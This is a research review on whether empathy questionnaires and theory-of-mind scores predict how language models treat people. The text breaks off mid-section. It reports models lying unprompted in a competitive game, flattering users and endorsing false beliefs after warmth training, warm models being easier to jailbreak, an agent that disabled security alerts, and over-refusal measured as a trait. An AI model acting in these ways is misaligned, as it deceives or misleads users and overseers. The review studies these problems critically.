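A person rating their own empathy can remember passing someone asleep in a doorway and feeling sorry, or feeling little. The rating will be imperfect, because memory is selective and most people like to think of themselves as kind, but it draws at least partly on those feelings.

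A model's rating of its own empathy may be based on something other than its behavior. Its training text contains many people's descriptions of themselves, and probably the questionnaire too. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so one model may deny having feelings while another calls itself caring. *What are we really measuring?* (Liu, 2026) reviews research in which programs predicted the pattern of people's questionnaire answers from the wording of the items alone. A model could therefore give a plausible set of answers without using any information about its own behavior.

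Low ratings are ambiguous too. An answer of 0 may mean "I have no feelings of any kind" rather than "I am callous."

### "Heartificial Intelligence"

In *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023) gave five questionnaires to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It replied in sentences instead of choosing ratings, so three annotators matched each reply to the nearest option, and the scores depended partly on their judgment. ChatGPT scored 34 out of 80 on the Empathy Quotient, compared with averages of about 42 for men and 47 for women. On the 16-item Toronto Empathy Questionnaire it scored 41 out of 64, close to the men's average of 44.

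Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested 11 models between June and November 2024. They used three ability tests for cognitive empathy and the Toronto questionnaire for affective empathy. The table shows three of the large models. The Strange Stories scores are out of 4, and the emotions and eyes scores are the share of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best human group |
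|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories (revised) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Seeing Emotions in the Eyes | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | 44.6 |

Williams and Rosman conclude that large models consistently outperform people at cognitive empathy but have much less affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. The Strange Stories test compared the models with children aged 12 or younger, among whom eight-year-olds scored highest. On the test that uses photographs of eyes, two of the three models did worse than people, and the third, GPT-4o, did better by a margin that was not statistically significant.

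The second half rests entirely on the Toronto questionnaire, and those scores look wrong. Half of its 16 statements describe a caring person and half a callous one, such as "Other people's misfortunes do not disturb me a great deal", an item quoted in *The association positive and negative empathy have with depressive symptoms*. According to the scoring key in *The impact of theory of mind, stress and professional experience on empathy*, "never" earns 0 points and "always" earns 4 on the caring statements, and the points run the other way on the callous ones. Someone who gives the same rating *k* to every statement therefore gets

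8*k* + 8(4 − *k*) = 32

whatever *k* is. Yet all 11 models scored 14 or less, and five scored exactly 0. To get 0 under this key, a model would have to answer "never" to every caring statement and "always" to every callous one. It is hard to believe that five models did this, including Microsoft's Copilot.

More probably, the models answered "never" to nearly everything, or gave no usable answer, and the researchers added up the ratings without reversing any. Their article describes the score as the sum of the ratings and leaves the details to a supplement. If they did not reverse the callous statements, even the most caring answers would add up to only 32, so a comparison with the human average of 44.6 would be meaningless. GPT-3.5 scored much higher on the same questionnaire in another study, which also suggests that the procedure explains the low scores, although the two studies tested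 different models.

Even if the questionnaire were scored correctly, the reported split would still compare skill on one kind of test with self-description on another. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index allows a fairer comparison because it has separate self-report scales for perspective-taking and empathic concern. In Schaaff and colleagues' study, ChatGPT scored 16 out of 28 for perspective-taking, compared with human averages of 17 to 18, and 11 for empathic concern, compared with human averages of 19 to 22. This is some evidence of a split in how one old model described itself. It does not show whether the model felt anything, since a developer could change the answers by training the model to describe itself differently.

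### Stated willingness to help

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, asked about particular acts instead of general feelings. Five models played 104 imaginary people, each with an age, an income and a personality. In character, the models rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to act in six situations, including donating, volunteering and recycling. Fifty-four real people rated the same situations. GPT-3.5 gave the highest average ratings, followed by the people, then GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 at similar levels, with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 lower.

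The researchers call these ratings prosocial behavior, but an agent gives up no time by rating volunteering a 7. The prompt had also specified each agent's levels of empathic concern and altruism. GPT-4o's ratings depended most on the altruism score, as the human ratings did. The human result is some evidence of how personality relates to intentions, while GPT-4o's result mainly shows that the model played the character in its prompt. This is useful for simulating a society but is little evidence about the model without an assigned character.

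The ratings also changed when the researchers added a policy to the prompt. A rule requiring the helpful act raised them most consistently across models. Financial incentives worked well on people but had mixed effects on the models.

### Checking whether the answers are stable

Reverse-worded statements, like the callous ones in the Toronto questionnaire, help detect a test-taker who agrees with everything. They work imperfectly even for people, because answers to the caring and callous statements form two separate factors in some research. Testers should also vary the order of the questions and response options.

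A more serious problem is that models describe themselves more favorably when the context reveals what the questions are for. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. They asked the questions one at a time in separate sessions, or in batches of up to 20. GPT-4's score for agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale when it received 20 questions together. Across all five traits, its scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

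Given only five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five survey had about the same effect as asking five together, which suggests that the model wasn't just keeping its answers consistent across questions. Changing the order of the questions or paraphrasing them made little difference. Reversing all the statements reduced the shift toward desirable scores to 0.54 standard deviations. If GPT-4 had merely been agreeing more, reversal should have pushed its scores in the undesirable direction.

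The answers were also highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 on every scale. High reliability does not rule out inflated self-ratings, because a model that overrates itself on every item also gives consistent answers.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a possible remedy on nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known personalities and was told to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction changed the scores significantly for all five traits in all nine models. The researchers then paired statements that were about equally flattering and asked which was more accurate. Looking good is harder in this format because a model that could rate itself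 as both kind and hardworking must now choose between them. Only four of the 45 shifts were still significant.

The paired answers matched the characters' intended personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 60 statements yield only 30 comparisons. The experiment also used deliberate faking as a stand-in for the shift models make unprompted. Still, a paired version of an empathy questionnaire would be harder to inflate than the usual rating scales.

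### Whether the human pattern reappears

When Davis analyzed the answers of more than 400 students, the statements fell into the same four groups for men and women: fantasy, perspective-taking, empathic concern and personal distress. If the questionnaire measures the same traits in models, their answers should group in a similar way. A simple version of the idea is

X = λW + ε

where X is the set of answers, W the underlying trait, λ the "loadings", meaning how strongly each answer reflects the trait, and ε error. A comparison between people and models requires similar loadings in both.

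*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that factor loadings differed substantially between models and people, and concludes that giving human personality tests to the models of the time was futile. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports more encouraging results from an exploratory analysis of 13 models. Larger models and instruction-tuned models came closer to the expected loadings, although fewer than 45 percent of the items loaded as expected for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Both papers studied general personality, so their results may not apply to empathy scales.

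If a model's answers don't follow the human pattern, that is a good reason to distrust a comparison with human scores. A match supports the comparison less than it seems to, because the research Liu reviews suggests that the wording of the statements may be enough to produce it. A model that has learned which self-descriptions tend to go together could reproduce the human pattern perfectly and still behave differently.

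### Comparing self-descriptions with behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared how 12 models described themselves with how they behaved in tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to agree with the user. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The large models did better. The share of links in the expected direction was 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

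They also told models to be agreeable and checked whether this changed the models' self-descriptions and behavior. With one wording of the instruction, a model that scored one standard deviation higher on self-reported agreeableness had about 50 times the odds of having received the instruction (e^3.95 ≈ 52). For sycophancy, the same difference multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (e^0.03), and by at most about 1.4 with other wordings. The instruction changed what the models wrote about themselves far more than it changed their tendency to give in to the user.

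This is good evidence against using a personality score to predict conduct, but it doesn't quite show that the models described themselves wrongly. The expected directions come from human psychology, in which agreeable people tend to conform, but a model could be kind and still stick to its answer. The main analysis also looked for links within each model, across different prompts and random settings, but instruction-trained models vary little in how they describe themselves. The study left out reasoning models.

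*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) used more closely matched measures of self-rating and behavior. In the study, 24 models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism and then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbor move. The models' self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the maximum, while they chose the generous option 65.6 percent of the time (d = 1.08). Grok 4 Fast had one of the largest gaps, rating itself at 89 percent but choosing the generous option 56 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices were slightly more generous than its self-rating: it rated itself at 81 percent and chose the generous option 85 percent of the time.

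The two percentages behind what Andric calls a "virtue signaling gap" are on different scales. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 does not predict that the model will be generous 77.5 percent of the time. If three of the 15 statements were reverse-worded, as the description suggests, a model that fully agreed with every statement would score 80 percent, very close to the average. The models also chose on behalf of a friend they were advising, and in one situation the generous option was to swim out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help, which may not be good advice.

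The correlation is more informative because it doesn't require the two scales to match. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose more generously (r = 0.36), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66. Researchers would need nearly 60 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of that size.

The gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave doesn't come only from using questionnaires built on human concepts. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements about things that models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers of 25 models formed five highly reliable factors. A group of model judges and 151 people then rated 2,500 samples of the models' behavior. The average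 correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A study that validated self-reports against a model judge would have reached a much more favorable conclusion.

### When self-descriptions do match behavior

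Contreras found one partial exception. Models' descriptions of their own wordiness correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings, about 71 percent of the maximum that the measures' reliability would allow. Wordiness may be easier for a model to describe than something like concern for others because it is concrete and visible in every reply.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) makes the fullest case for self-reports. It argues that the earlier failures may be due to the method, because Big Five scores are too broad to predict particular actions well and researchers usually gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions. The study uses 11 models and four tasks to compare Big Five items with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts a specific action from someone's attitudes and intentions toward it. It also compares answers given in the same session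 as the task with answers given in a separate one. It concludes that self-reports match behavior in some cases but not others, and that agreement is best when specific questions are asked in the same session as the task.

The question "Would you tell a user about a flaw in a plan they are proud of?" has a much clearer link to conduct than the statement "I have tender, concerned feelings", and a tester can check the answer directly. Agreement between a model's answers and its conduct is harder to interpret when both come from the same session. A model that has just written that it would point out the flaw still has that answer in its context when the user presents the plan, and may point out the flaw only to stay consistent. Results from separate sessions matter more for most users, who never give a model a questionnaire before asking for its help.

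## Asking whether the scores predict prosocial conduct

Because models describe themselves unreliably, a developer who wants to show that a model will treat people well may go back to its ability scores. People who understand others treat them somewhat better on average, so it is tempting to expect the same of a model that does well on false-belief stories or emotional-intelligence tests. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

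1. A high score shows that the model understands other people.
2. In people, understanding others goes with treating them kindly.
3. Whatever connects understanding and kindness in people also exists in models.
4. A high score is therefore evidence that the model has a prosocial disposition.

Failures on altered stories and failures to act on correct inferences cast doubt on the first premise. Even if a model passed every such check, that would not establish the conclusion. Research on people can support the second premise, but the third needs evidence about models.

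### Understanding and kindness in people

*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to 12. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores also tended to score higher on prosocial behavior, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlation was similar for tests about thoughts and tests about emotions, and it appeared for helping, cooperating and comforting. It was slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

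Children, at least, do tend to behave more prosocially if they score higher on theory of mind, but Imuta and colleagues call the link "relatively weak". A correlation of 0.19 means that differences in theory of mind account for less than 4 percent of the differences in prosocial behavior (0.19² ≈ 0.036). If both scores follow a bell curve, a child in the top half for theory of mind has about a 56 percent chance of also being in the top half for prosocial behavior, compared with 50 percent for a child picked at random. That difference is real across thousands of children, but it is little help in predicting how any one of them will behave, and a developer usually wants to know about one model.

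The link may not last into the teenage years. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked children and adolescents to do an extra task and told them they could skip it. Better theory of mind went with more helping among children but less among adolescents. This is a single study, and the 2016 review can't settle the matter because it stops at age 12.

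Bullying is a harder test of the premise. Psychologists used to assume that bullies don't realize how much they hurt others. Some later argued that bullies understand others well, since spreading a rumor or turning a group against someone takes a good sense of what people think. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined 128 studies of bullying roles, covering 187,454 children and adolescents. Bullies were no better or worse than others at theory of mind, but they had less empathy, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22. Children who defended victims scored higher on both, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.32.

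A child with a good theory-of-mind score is therefore somewhat more likely to defend victims, but no less likely to bully them. Most of these studies measured theory of mind with tasks and empathy with questionnaires, so the difference between the theory-of-mind and empathy results may partly reflect how bullies describe themselves. The result from tasks matters more for judging models, because models do well on tasks.

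People with stronger psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a habit of manipulating others, do slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks, although they are the usual example of understanding without concern. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found a correlation of −0.126 between these traits and task performance. The correlation was similar (−0.112) for tasks that meet Quesque and Rossetti's two criteria for a theory-of-mind test. These results only partly fit a common theory, described in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, that people with psychopathic traits lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy. The theory would explain how they can charm people whose feelings they don't share.

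Psychopathy is therefore associated with poorer understanding of others, but the effect is small. Someone whose psychopathic traits are two standard deviations above average would be expected to score about a quarter of a standard deviation below average on theory of mind, or roughly the 40th percentile. About four in ten such people would still score above average, so a high score is very weak evidence against even a strongly callous personality.

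### What connects the two

The weak link between scores and prosocial conduct in people has several possible explanations, each with different implications for models. Understanding others might make people kinder by itself, or it might help them do whatever they already wanted to do. Stéphane Côté and colleagues tested the second idea in two studies of emotion-regulation knowledge, which means knowing how to change emotions so that a situation turns out well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes both studies.

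Côté concluded from two studies that emotional intelligence is not the same as character. In one, people reported how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self, then took points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a person's chances in a lottery, but the lottery would be cancelled if everyone took the maximum. People who valued kindness acted more in the group's interest, and this link was stronger among those who were good at emotion regulation. In the other study, people who agreed with cynical statements about trust reported more bad behavior toward coworkers, such as embarrassing them in public. This link was also stronger among people who were good at emotion regulation.

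A simplified equation shows the pattern. Let D be how much someone cares about others, with negative values for someone inclined to exploit them, and let S be social skill:

conduct = a + bD + cS + d(D × S)

One more unit of skill changes conduct by c + dD. If c is zero and d is positive, more skill makes caring people kinder and exploitative people worse. Skill and kindness will then correlate positively in any population where most people care about others to some extent, even though skill alone doesn't motivate kindness. The correlation of 0.19 in children could have arisen this way. If so, it depends on how caring those children were and would not carry over to a group whose typical D is different or unknown.

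Prosocial behavior may also improve theory of mind. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* suggests that children who act kindly have a richer social life, which gives them more chances to learn how other people think. The study found a link between the two in girls but not boys, while an earlier study it cites found the link only in boys. These differences may be due to chance, since Imuta and colleagues' 2016 review found similar links in both sexes.

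An explanation that relies on children's social lives does not apply to a model, which has not learned about people by making and losing friends. There is also no good evidence that another person's distress moves a model as it moves most children. However, developers can create a link between understanding people and helping them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the usual method in *Understanding Large Language Models*. People label a model's outputs by how well they match the desired behavior, and further training then makes the preferred kind of output more common. A model trained this way may well use what it infers about users to help them.

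This is the best case for the third premise, but it makes the score less important. The developer's choices set the value of D, and a different developer could train the same underlying model to sell people things they don't need without lowering its score on the Sally–Anne story. We have to look at a model's conduct to find out which kind of training it has had and whether it worked.

### Raising the score and measuring the help

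If understanding led to kindness in models, then improving a model's theory of mind should improve how it treats people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They prompted the models either to think ahead and reflect or to take the other person's perspective. They also trained the models on theory-of-mind problems, using worked examples (supervised training) or, for Llama only, rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). All these methods raised scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks.

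The researchers then measured how helpful the models were in conversation. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement in tasks with a definite goal, such as solving math problems, writing code or editing a document with a simulated user. On a set of school and college questions, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 83.2 percent to at most 83.4 percent, and Llama's fell from 71.4 percent to between 69.6 and 71.0 percent.

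The results for emotional support were more encouraging. The table shows how much each method changed the ratings of replies in two sets of conversations, one about mental-health counseling and one about emotional support more broadly. Without any of the methods, the average ratings in these three columns ranged from about 5.9 to 8.4.

| Model and method | Empathy (counseling / support) | Safety (counseling / support) | Ethical (counseling / support) |
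|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reflection prompt | +0.33 / +0.19 | +0.12 / +0.09 | +0.18 / +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, perspective prompt | +0.39 / +0.16 | +0.05 / +0.02 | +0.04 / +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, supervised training | +0.04 / +0.14 | +0.02 / +0.09 | +0.23 / +0.14 |
| Llama, reflection prompt | +0.10 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.07 | −0.13 / +0.14 |
| Llama, perspective prompt | +0.20 / +0.16 | +0.20 / +0.05 | −0.05 / +0.16 |
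| Llama, supervised training | +0.01 / +0.02 | +0.16 / −0.11 | −0.27 / −0.16 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | +0.10 / +0.09 | +0.08 / −0.12 | −0.35 / −0.40 |

GPT-4o improved slightly on nearly every measure. Llama improved with prompts, but after training its ethical ratings fell significantly on both collections. Reinforcement learning made Llama's replies slightly more empathic but clearly less ethical, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding and good conduct rise together. Gong and colleagues warn that training can increase both safety and ethical risks, but the evidence on safety is mixed. Llama's safety ratings fell on only one collection, and supervised training significantly raised them on the other.

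Better theory of mind probably did not cause the decline, because the prompts also raised theory-of-mind scores without significantly lowering any safety or ethical rating. A more likely explanation is that additional training of almost any kind can disturb habits a small model learned earlier. Gong and colleagues could have tested this by training Llama on stories unrelated to mental states.

One hundred people also chatted with the models about a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and ranked anonymous replies from the different versions. They hardly agreed on which version was best. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. The unaltered GPT-4o had an average rank of 2.53 out of 4, and the best altered version had 2.43.

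One example suggests why the gains were so small. When a user mentioned taking photos at an art gallery, the unaltered model offered to answer any questions, while versions with the theory-of-mind prompts guessed what the user might want to ask. Some people will like such guesses and others will find them presumptuous. Guessing at unstated wishes also has little to do with whether a model would act against its user's interests.

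Both models are from 2024, and researchers designed the training methods for stories rather than conversations, so better methods might produce larger benefits. So far, higher theory-of-mind scores have not reliably led to more help, even in a study that deliberately raised them.

### Deceiving, bargaining and persuading

Some researchers treat a high theory-of-mind score as a possible warning sign. Keller and Eisenmann recall an old argument from developmental psychology that deliberately deceiving someone involves planning for them to believe something false, which requires understanding that people can have false beliefs. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, accordingly propose that developers measure theory of mind when assessing whether a model might deceive its users or overseers.

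Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, studied whether models deceive without being told to. The instructions for their main game don't mention lying. A model secretly chooses A or B, then sends the other player a message before that player chooses. The model earns points if the two choices match, and the other player earns points if they differ. A model that has picked A therefore gains by writing "I've decided to choose B", since a trusting opponent will then pick A.

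All 18 models misstated their choice in some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in this game than in a version where every outcome was worth zero points, and 11 did so more often when the message came early enough to influence the opponent. Only four did so more often than in a cooperative game. Reminding the models that "lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight of them. It eliminated false messages in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B kept sending them at a fairly high rate.

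Among models that scored higher on separate reasoning tests, the rate of lying also depended more on the payoffs. For example, scores on a causal reasoning test correlated at 0.57 with how much more often a model lied in the competitive game than in the game without points. With 17 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Two models trained to reason, Magistral Small and the "thinking" version of Qwen3 30B, misstated their choices much more often than closely related models without that training.

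These results do not show that better theory of mind makes models deceptive, because Taylor and Bergen measured reasoning rather than theory of mind and their evidence is correlational. They also note that deception doesn't require a theory of mind, since some birds feign injury to protect their young without necessarily representing what a predator believes. A false message in a competitive game may be no worse than a bluff at poker. The highest rates of false messages were around 50 percent, which is how often a player would misstate their choice if they wanted their messages to reveal nothing.

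Still, the findings count against the argument that understanding leads to kindness. If that argument were right, more capable models would use their abilities to help the other player. In Ackerman's game of asking and telling, written reasoning also made models more willing to lie to opponents, although the newest models lied less than earlier ones. That decline illustrates that developers can change how a model behaves without making it less capable.

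Bargaining games also test what theory of mind adds. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games between language-model agents, with $10 at stake and up to five rounds to reach a deal. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also had some agents think about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, or about the other player's, before acting.

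The researchers report that these theory-of-mind prompts brought the agents closer to human norms, but the norm depended on the assigned character. A fair proposer should keep half of the money, a selfless one at most 30 percent and a greedy one at least 70 percent. "Alignment with human norms" in this study therefore means playing the assigned character convincingly, even an unpleasant one, and a prompt that made a greedy agent greedier would count as an improvement.

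Even that benefit is uncertain. For opening proposals, agents that thought about the other player came closer to the norm than agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by 0.16 on the researchers' measure of deviation, but agents that did no reasoning were closer by 0.14. For accepting offers, the combined theory-of-mind prompt did clearly better than no reasoning. Most of the differences between reasoning methods did not hold up when Yadav and colleagues reanalyzed the data to allow for similarities among games.

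The assigned character had a much clearer effect. Agents told to be greedy chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, and agents told to be selfless chose a generous one in 740 of 899. A few words in the prompt determined D in the equation above, and the agent then pursued it. The greedy agents still fell short of the norm, averaging 60 to 64 percent of the money. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training to be cooperative held the agents back, but they had no models without that training for comparison.

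Theory of mind could also make models more persuasive. Yadav and colleagues warn that people could misuse models with strong theory of mind to influence what others buy or to exploit their emotional weaknesses. They did not test this, and persuasion doesn't always require understanding the listener, since presenting many facts or a well-practiced pitch can also work.

### Training a model to sound warm

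Readers' ratings of empathic replies might seem closer to measuring kindness than false-belief scores, because a reply that expresses concern at least looks caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when developers train models to give that impression. They took chatbot replies from real conversations, made them warmer by adding empathy and validation and using a less formal tone, and kept the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, and human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

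The warm models also made more errors than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. (The article's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

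Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the gap in error rates to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on new replies was not enough to cause the warm models' increase in errors.

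This is direct evidence that a model can seem more caring while serving unhappy people worse. It doesn't show that warmer models always serve people worse. People often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models may have learned the two habits together from human writing. Training data that combined sympathy with firm corrections might teach models to be kind without softening the truth.

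In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training made models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into producing harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang then built training conversations in which the assistant stays warm while calming a disagreeable user. They report better results with this method, which suggests that the safety cost comes at least partly from the choice of training data rather than from warmth itself.

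Models also flatter users without special training for warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced the term "social sycophancy" for excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. One of its tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's consensus was that the writer had behaved badly, the models approved of the behavior in 42 percent of cases on average, ranging from 18 to 65 percent. Reddit users can be harsh judges, so the models may be right in some of these cases, but a disagreement rate of 65 percent is hard to explain that way.

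Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair it.

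The harm partly falls on people outside the conversation. If a user has quarreled with a friend and the model takes the user's side, the user may rate the model highly for empathy and never apologize to the friend. Neither study measured theory of mind, so it is unclear whether the models infer what each user wants to hear or just tend to agree with everyone. Reading the user accurately would help a model flatter more effectively, but it would also help the model disagree tactfully.

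### Why a low score can still be informative

Understanding people still matters for good conduct. A well-meaning model that misreads people will harm them by mistake, for instance by joking with someone who is frightened, or by assuming that a patient knows about a drug interaction that nobody has explained. Despite their disappointing results, Gong and colleagues call theory of mind essential for social interaction, and they cite Street (2024) for the view that advanced models need it to work well with people. They also argue that a model with better theory of mind should be able to work out what a user means by an incomplete request. This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because an instruction rarely spells out everything the person wants.

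This argument implies that understanding people is nearly necessary for treating them well, but not sufficient, so a low score can lower our confidence in a model much more than a high score raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 models treat users well and 100 do not. Nearly all of the good models understand people, and 95 of them get a high score on a theory-of-mind test. Most of the bad models understand people too, and 80 of them get a high score. A high score then raises the probability that a model treats users well from 50% to about 54%, while a low score lowers it to 20%.

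| Invented example | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Treat users well | 95 | 5 |
| Do not treat users well | 80 | 20 |
| Share that treat users well | 54% | 20% |

Before the test, we would give any one model a 50 percent chance of treating users well. A high score raises that to 54 percent, and a low score reduces it to 20 percent. Statisticians describe the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a good model divided by its probability for a bad one:

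high score: 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19  low score: 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1.19 raises the odds by only 19%. The ratio for a low score cuts them to a quarter.

The asymmetry depends on the test being sound. If confusing stories or a faulty answer key caused 15 more models in each group to score low, 20 good and 35 bad models would have low scores. The share of good models among the low scorers would rise from 20 to 36 percent, so a low score would be weaker evidence of a problem. The asymmetry also has little practical use on tests such as the standard Sally–Anne stories, where models almost never score low. Harder tests like FANToM, where recent models still lose points, are more likely to reveal a model that misreads people.

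A high score may not be reassuring even if it slightly raises confidence that a model will treat people well, because a model that understands people can do more harm if it treats them badly. In the invented example, 46 percent of high-scoring models and 80 percent of low-scoring models treat users badly. Suppose a bad model with a high score does three times as much harm as one with a low score, because it is better at deceiving people. The expected harm is then 0.46 × 3 ≈ 1.4 for a high-scoring model and 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 for a low-scoring one. Without other evidence about its conduct, the high-scoring model is riskier to deploy, even though it is more likely to be good.

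## Designing a test that could support a claim about disposition

Evidence of how a model treats people has to come from its behavior, and few benchmarks provide such evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and natural language processing conferences, and found weaknesses in almost every paper. Many of these weaknesses come from decisions that a tester should make before testing any model.

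### Stating the claim and what would refute it

The claim "Our model cares about people" is too vague to test, because its defenders can explain away any bad result as a misunderstanding. To make it testable, they would have to state who might be harmed, what would have to be given up to help them, and how often the model helps.

Suppose a model has to finish a transport company's delivery schedule by five o'clock. It reads that the manufacturer has recalled the brakes on one van, and that nobody has told Omar, who is about to drive it. If the model stops to warn Omar, it will miss the deadline. Its developer might claim that in situations like this, where someone faces a danger they don't know about, the model warns them at least 95 percent of the time, even if it fails its task as a result and nobody is checking.

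The developer can then work out which results would support or contradict the claim. If the test has 360 situations drawn at random, nine failures or fewer would support a rate above 95 percent at the usual level of confidence, and 28 or more would contradict it. Anything in between would be inconclusive. Without such limits, the developer and a critic could draw opposite conclusions from the same 20 failures.

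The claim also needs defined terms. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of the papers had a widely accepted definition. These figures are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Concern in particular needs a definition that separates it from understanding. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and turned off security alerts because it thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications. This was dangerous, but the agent had apparently misread the instruction. In Omar's case, the tester should therefore record whether the model realized that he didn't know about the recall. If it didn't, its silence is weak evidence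 about its concern.

### Saying what concern should go with

A definition of concern should also cover how concern relates to other traits. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write down these relations before they write the test. A nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, is a set of expected relations between traits and between traits and behavior. A trait is defined by its relations in the network, and a test of that trait is valid to the extent that scores follow the expected pattern.

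Freiesleben's example is reasoning. One theory of human abilities places narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities such as reasoning, with a general factor above them all. A network for concern might include these predictions:

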